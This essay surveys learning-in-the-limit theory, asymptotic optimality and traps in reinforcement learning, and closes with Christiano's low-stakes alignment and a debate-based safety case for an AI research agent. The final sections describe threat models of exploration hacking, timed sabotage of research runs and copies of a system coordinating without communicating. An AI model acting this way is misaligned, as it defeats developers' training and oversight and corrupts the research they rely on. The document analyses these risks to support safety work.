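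*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) acknowledges that nothing limits the early mistakes. A generator could produce a million invalid strings before starting to use the method above. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) determines exactly which classes of languages permit success, including classes too large to list. But its theorem does not bound how many examples the learner needs, not even with a bound that varies by language.

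Other recent work makes the task more realistic. A generator that names only even numbers never makes a mistake but may miss half of the language, so several papers study how much of the language a generator can cover. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) sets separate standards for precision, the share of the output that is correct, and recall, the share of the language that the output covers. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) limits what the generator can remember. It gives an example of three languages where no generator can succeed on all three if it remembers only its own previous guess.

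*GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal results on these questions, uses the same three languages in a setting where the adversary can add a generator's earlier outputs to the data, much as text from language models ends up in later training data. In this setting, a deterministic generator that must always propose a language from the list can fail even with unlimited memory. The earlier example of such a failure used four languages.

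### What use is a theorem about the limit?

The best argument for such theorems is that they separate fundamental obstacles from problems that engineers might solve. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* defends the model as isolating the "informational foundations" of generation from statistical assumptions and implementation details. If no learner can succeed even in the limit, none can succeed by a deadline, however much computing power it has. If some learner can succeed in the limit, a system's failure must have another cause.

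Limit theorems can also suggest what to build, as they did in work on agents. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that Hutter proposed, is not even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, because it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter responded by adding bursts of exploration, and suggested that randomness might help overcome their own negative results on computable policies. Inq combines lasting exploration with randomness. Cohen and colleagues compared it with weakly optimal agents in small grid worlds, and described its exploration method as tractable for more manageable classes of environments. The theorems do not determine how much an agent should explore in its first thousand steps.

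The practical benefit of logical induction is still only a hope. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggest using simpler traders in a limited domain and finding approximate prices with standard optimization methods. They say that whether the result would reason well is an empirical question.

Researchers who prove these theorems have also argued against relying on them. Lattimore and Hutter write that in practice "we usually care about more immediate behaviour". Leike and colleagues advise being skeptical of asymptotic optimality. They would rather give finite guarantees, but think this is probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

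Other standards of optimality for general agents can be just as permissive. By one standard, a policy is optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments. This includes the policy of a Bayesian agent that behaves terribly because its prior was badly chosen, which Leike also shows can happen.

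In 1997, Solomonoff defended his incomputable formula as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg recently replied that this advice excludes almost nothing, because for any computable prediction method we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method an approximation of Solomonoff's formula. The theory also does not determine which approximations are better in the short term, and none of them has the universal reliability that made the formula attractive. Sterkenburg recommends asking instead which assumptions a learning method makes and for what data they are appropriate.

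I think this objection is right about systems already in use. A company that deploys a predictor needs to know how its errors depend on the data it will meet, and it cannot learn this just from knowing that the predictor approximates an ideal one. The objection is weaker against impossibility theorems, which apply to every system of the kind they describe. Even these theorems can matter less in practice than they seem to, because they often depend on very large classes of worlds. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the environment that defeats a computable policy is roughly as complex as the policy and is designed specifically to defeat it. For some smaller classes, including certain environments with finitely many states, a computer with a source of random numbers can run Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy.

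## Do the remedies for the short run work for a learner that acts?

Learning theorists devised their limits on retractions, and the other conditions that rule out absurd answers in the short run, for an inquirer who only observes. An ornithologist who wrongly concludes that all ravens are black can withdraw the conclusion when a white one appears, and the mistake has no effect on the ravens. An agent that acts is in a harder position, because its choices determine what it observes and some of its mistakes are permanent. If it destroys a machine because of a wrong conclusion, withdrawing the conclusion does not restore the machine.

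*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action a always brings a reward of 1, while action b leads to a state in which every later reward is 0, whatever the agent does. In the other, the two actions are exchanged. Someone watching another agent act would learn from a single step which world is actual. The agent would learn this too, but it has to take the step itself, and if it chooses wrongly the knowledge is useless because it can no longer earn any reward. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it has an even chance of ruin in both worlds. If it favours one action, its chance of ruin is higher in the world where that action is the wrong one.

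Kosoy calls the fatal state a trap. Because of traps, no algorithm can keep its regret small in both worlds, even though there are only two. Researchers usually avoid the difficulty by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and letting the agent start afresh in each one. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low episodic regret eventually enter every trap they encounter if they cover sufficiently general classes of environments.

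### Why a thorough explorer comes to grief

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret, because an agent need only eventually do as well as it can from whatever situation it is then in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker requirement is dangerous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

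An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable kind of situation in which following a fixed plan for k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. A person or an autopilot with no way to come to harm would have very little power to act.

The theorem assumes that the actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. The proof then uses a rival world that agrees with the actual one so far, as the arguments about ravens did:

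1. Suppose that the agent carries out the fatal plan only finitely often, say three times, and survives.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves like the actual one until the agent completes the plan a fourth time, and then gives maximal rewards forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent must become nearly optimal there too.
3. The agent never completes the plan a fourth time, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second, it keeps coming within one step of permanent maximal reward and turning away, and it earns less by a margin that does not shrink. That contradicts its optimality. (For plans of several steps, an induction on their length shows that the agent does keep coming within one step.)
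4. The agent therefore carries out the plan infinitely often, with a chance of at least ε of destruction each time. If ε is 1%, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and this chance tends to zero as the attempts continue.

A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose gap from the best value vanishes only on average. Either such an agent is destroyed, or destruction becomes inaccessible from situations that make up a lasting share of its time. Cohen and colleagues add that the same is true of all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and the one that uses Thompson sampling, even if there is a heaven.

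One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem does not establish when the destruction will happen, since an asymptotically optimal agent may be very cautious for its first million steps. A designer who needs a machine to last ten years therefore cannot conclude that it will fail within that time. The theorem does show that a guarantee of eventual optimality in every computable world is incompatible with lasting safety in a dangerous one.

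AIXI, the idealized Bayesian agent, lacks this guarantee because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that can always get a reward of 1/2 from a known action. A second action may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or may never give one. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable where exploration is dangerous.

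### A limit on changes of policy

The nearest counterpart of a limit on retractions is a limit on how often an agent changes its policy. In *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019) wanted such a limit for practical reasons. In medicine, for example, experts may have to approve each new treatment policy before anyone uses it. The paper presents its measure as an extension of switching costs in online learning, so the comparison with retractions is this report's inference.

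Their agent plays K episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. Whenever the policy changes between episodes, they count the combinations of step and state at which the new policy chooses a different action. The sum of these counts is the switching cost. With high probability, their algorithm keeps its regret over T = HK steps below a multiple of √(H⁴SAT), apart from logarithmic factors, and its switching cost below a multiple of

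H³SA log(K/A)

An earlier algorithm with the same regret might change its policy after almost every episode.

The saving comes from updating estimates constantly but acting on the updates only at growing intervals. Bai and colleagues took the idea from a method for choosing among slot machines that plays each chosen machine in longer and longer runs. If each run increases the total number of plays on that machine by half, a million plays take only about 34 runs.

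A low switching cost means little without a bound on regret, because an agent that never changes its policy has a switching cost of zero. The bound excludes such agents, just as the requirement of reliability excluded methods that never retract because they always answer "yes". Bai and colleagues also prove that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T must have a switching cost of at least a constant multiple of HSA.

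But the two bounds still permit any policy in the first episode. A bad one adds at most H to the regret and 2HS to the switching cost, and a slightly larger constant in each bound would cover that. Schulte's limit on retractions was stricter, because in Goodman's riddle it forbade predicting blue after even two green emeralds. The harm from a bad episode is limited only because the agent then starts afresh. If the first episode could permanently destroy the agent, changing policy rarely would not protect it.

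### Learners that admit ignorance

A closer counterpart to "no answer yet" appears in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), where a learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know". An opponent chooses the cases, and the learner sees the answer, possibly with noise, each time it says "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a limit B(ε, δ). The guarantee of accuracy assumes the true rule belongs to a class the learner knows.

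In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One unknown patron, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever present, unless another unknown patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 patrons, over a million different groups could turn up, but there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner predicts only when all the pairs not yet ruled out imply the same outcome. Otherwise the owner says "I don't know", sees what happens, and rules out at least one pair. The owner therefore says "I don't know" at most 379 times and never makes a wrong prediction.

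When estimating a coin's chance of heads, the learner says "I don't know" until it has seen as many tosses as Hoeffding's inequality requires, which is 738 for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence.

Li and colleagues compare their standard with PAC learning and with limits on the number of mistakes. The comparison with formal learning theory is an inference. In that theory, a reliable method may withhold an answer for any length of time before it generalizes, whereas Li and colleagues' learner may not guess and must keep the number of times it says "I don't know" within a limit set in advance. In Goodman's riddle, the next emerald might be the first blue one however many green ones the learner has seen, so it has to say "I don't know" about every emerald until a blue one appears, and it cannot meet any limit. The natural rule, which predicts green until a blue emerald appears and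 blue from then on, makes at most one mistake. If the last possible switching time is emerald 100, the learner can succeed, but it may have to say "I don't know" 100 times.

Even for questions that do have a limit, a ban on mistakes can force a learner to say "I don't know" many times. Suppose an unknown rule says "yes" exactly when certain of n conditions all hold. A learner allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most n + 1 times. A learner forbidden to make mistakes may have to say "I don't know" a number of times proportional to 2^(n/2), which is about a million when n is 40.

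An agent must also decide what to do when it does not know. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who pays to use roads whose costs depend on unknown weights. A traveller who guesses the weights may settle on a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12. A traveller who recognizes that the data do not determine the cost of one stretch can provisionally treat it as free, try it, and find the cheaper route. Trying the stretch is sensible when a bad road costs a few units more. If the stretch might end at a cliff, recognizing that its cost is unknown is instead a reason to keep away or ask someone.

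### Asking an adviser

At each step, Kosoy's agent can act for itself or delegate the choice to an adviser, and it sees what the adviser does. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least some fixed chance of taking an action that is best in the long term.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. At the start of each stretch of time, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action in that state under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls very low, so there is a small chance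 that it discards the true one and enters a trap.

If the agent plans over a horizon of about h steps, its regret grows as h^(3/4) and its delegations as h^(1/4). Ignoring all other factors, an agent with a horizon of 100 million steps would lose about 1% of the achievable reward and delegate about 100 times. It matters that both regret and delegations grow more slowly than the horizon. An agent that always delegated would never enter a trap, but it might do no better than an adviser who chooses at random among safe actions.

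A bound of this kind restricts even the first action. In the example with two worlds, an agent can enter the trap at the first step and still be asymptotically optimal. An agent that loses at most 1% of the achievable reward can have at most about a 1% chance of entering the trap at that step, because it would get no reward afterwards.

The bound is less useful when there are many hypotheses, because it contains a factor that grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000. Unless the unspecified constant is very small, the 1% then becomes more than the whole reward at the same horizon, and the bound rules nothing out. The theorem also covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

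The guarantee also depends heavily on the adviser. Kosoy argues that an agent cannot avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that consulting a person is often easier than writing that knowledge down. But the first condition covers every state the agent might reach, including states no adviser has visited. A surgeon's good record does not prove that the surgeon will safely perform a kind of operation nobody has done before, and trusting the adviser in unvisited states likewise requires induction.

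### Keeping a policy that works

A stable method never gives up a true answer. An agent with the corresponding guarantee would never replace a policy with a worse one. This comparison is also an inference, and the two aims differ because a policy can be worth keeping without being the best.

When rewards are random, an agent can't be certain that a new policy is better than its old one, but a simple test can keep the risk of a mistaken switch small. Suppose that each policy earns between 0 and 1 per episode, that episodes are independent, and that the agent tries each policy for 300 episodes. It switches only if the new policy's average is at least 0.1 higher. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the new policy is no better, the chance of a switch is below 5%. For a series of replacements, the agent could allow a 2.5% risk of a mistaken switch in the first test, 1.25% in the second and so on, which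 keeps the total risk below 5%. Genin divides up the permitted reversals of a statistical method in the same way.

The test requires running an unproven policy 300 times, and in a dangerous world even one run may be too risky. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves the exploring to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. When it does not defer, it does what is best according to its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring tends to zero. They assume that the mentor's policy is on Mentee's list of possible policies, and that Mentee does not become increasingly far-sighted.

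The mentor can be an agent that people already trust, and the result then comes close to guaranteeing that the new policy will be no worse than the old one. In a small simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But the theorem holds only in the limit, and it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position. If Mentee acts on a false belief early on and destroys itself, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor could do no better from that position. Kosoy's bound on regret, despite its restrictions, would include that loss.

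### When no single mistake matters much

A different response is to use the agent only where it cannot do much harm in a few steps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined this condition in *low stakes alignment* (2021). Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the total value achieved, supposing that the system behaves well ever after. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what it has done. The aim is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of the order of

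ρk√T

Christiano compares this with the regret bounds of online learning. If we ignore constants and set ρ to 1 and k to 100, the loss after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is 0.01 per decision. The system may do badly whenever circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would equal the whole amount at stake, and the bound would not rule out losing all of it. A commenter on the post restates the condition as the absence of traps within a small set of actions.

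The bound is an aim that has not been proved for present systems. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, provably achieves such a bound only when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped, and for neural networks it is not. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway. The argument also requires an objective that correctly values each decision, and finding one is the problem that Christiano wanted to isolate. Even when each decision has low stakes, people's situation can deteriorate in many small steps if they cannot understand what a system is doing.

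### A safety case based on debate

Developers write a safety case to show, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a human or a simulated human decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The case rests on four claims:

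1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends out a research paper, which must survive repeated debates, and the developers reset the data centre.

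Buhl and colleagues call the first two claims an asymptotic guarantee. The research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines such a guarantee as a proof that a process will meet some specification if it gets enough resources, such as training time or good human data. This limit concerns resources rather than observations, but developers still need to know when they have enough. They can see that further training brings little improvement, but they would see the same if the debaters were deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reinforce, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Here again, the learner's choices determine what it learns from. The sketch requires evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain it.

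Even a successful asymptotic argument leaves some errors. If the error rate after training is ε′, the bound on the total loss becomes a multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T

Per decision, the first part shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′. The case therefore needs low stakes no matter how long training continues.

Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least ten in a run is about one in nine million. But over a thousand runs the same rate gives 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage a hundred runs if the system can choose when to take them. UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might control its failures in this way. Resetting the data centre between runs makes it harder to coordinate across them, though Buhl and colleagues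 accept that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

They also say that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that it fails where a few errors can do great harm. In those cases the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late.

### Replies in 2026

The sketch relied on a debate protocol that guarantees honesty only on average over questions, which still allows well-placed errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove a stronger result for the same class of problems. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims to debate further.

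Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie if he picks one paper at random from her two thirds. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive. With five levels of such argument, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand repetitions will probably expose one. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

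The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This helps with the second claim of the safety case. It does not show that training will produce a Bob who plays this way, which is the first claim, or that the final human judgments are right.

Evidence about the judges is mixed. The sketch would use simulated human judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that weaker AI models respond to debate differently from humans. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about using weak judges to provide rewards. The results need not conflict, since the first paper measures whether judges revise beliefs they held before the debate. The second does not test the full safety case, and notes that the case also depends on assumptions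 about convergence, exploration and arguments whose flaws neither debater can find.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how AI researchers use safety cases. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used one to justify a system they have already developed. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because its training and monitoring are planned together with the argument. But the sketch considers only one route to harm in detail, the sabotage of research papers.
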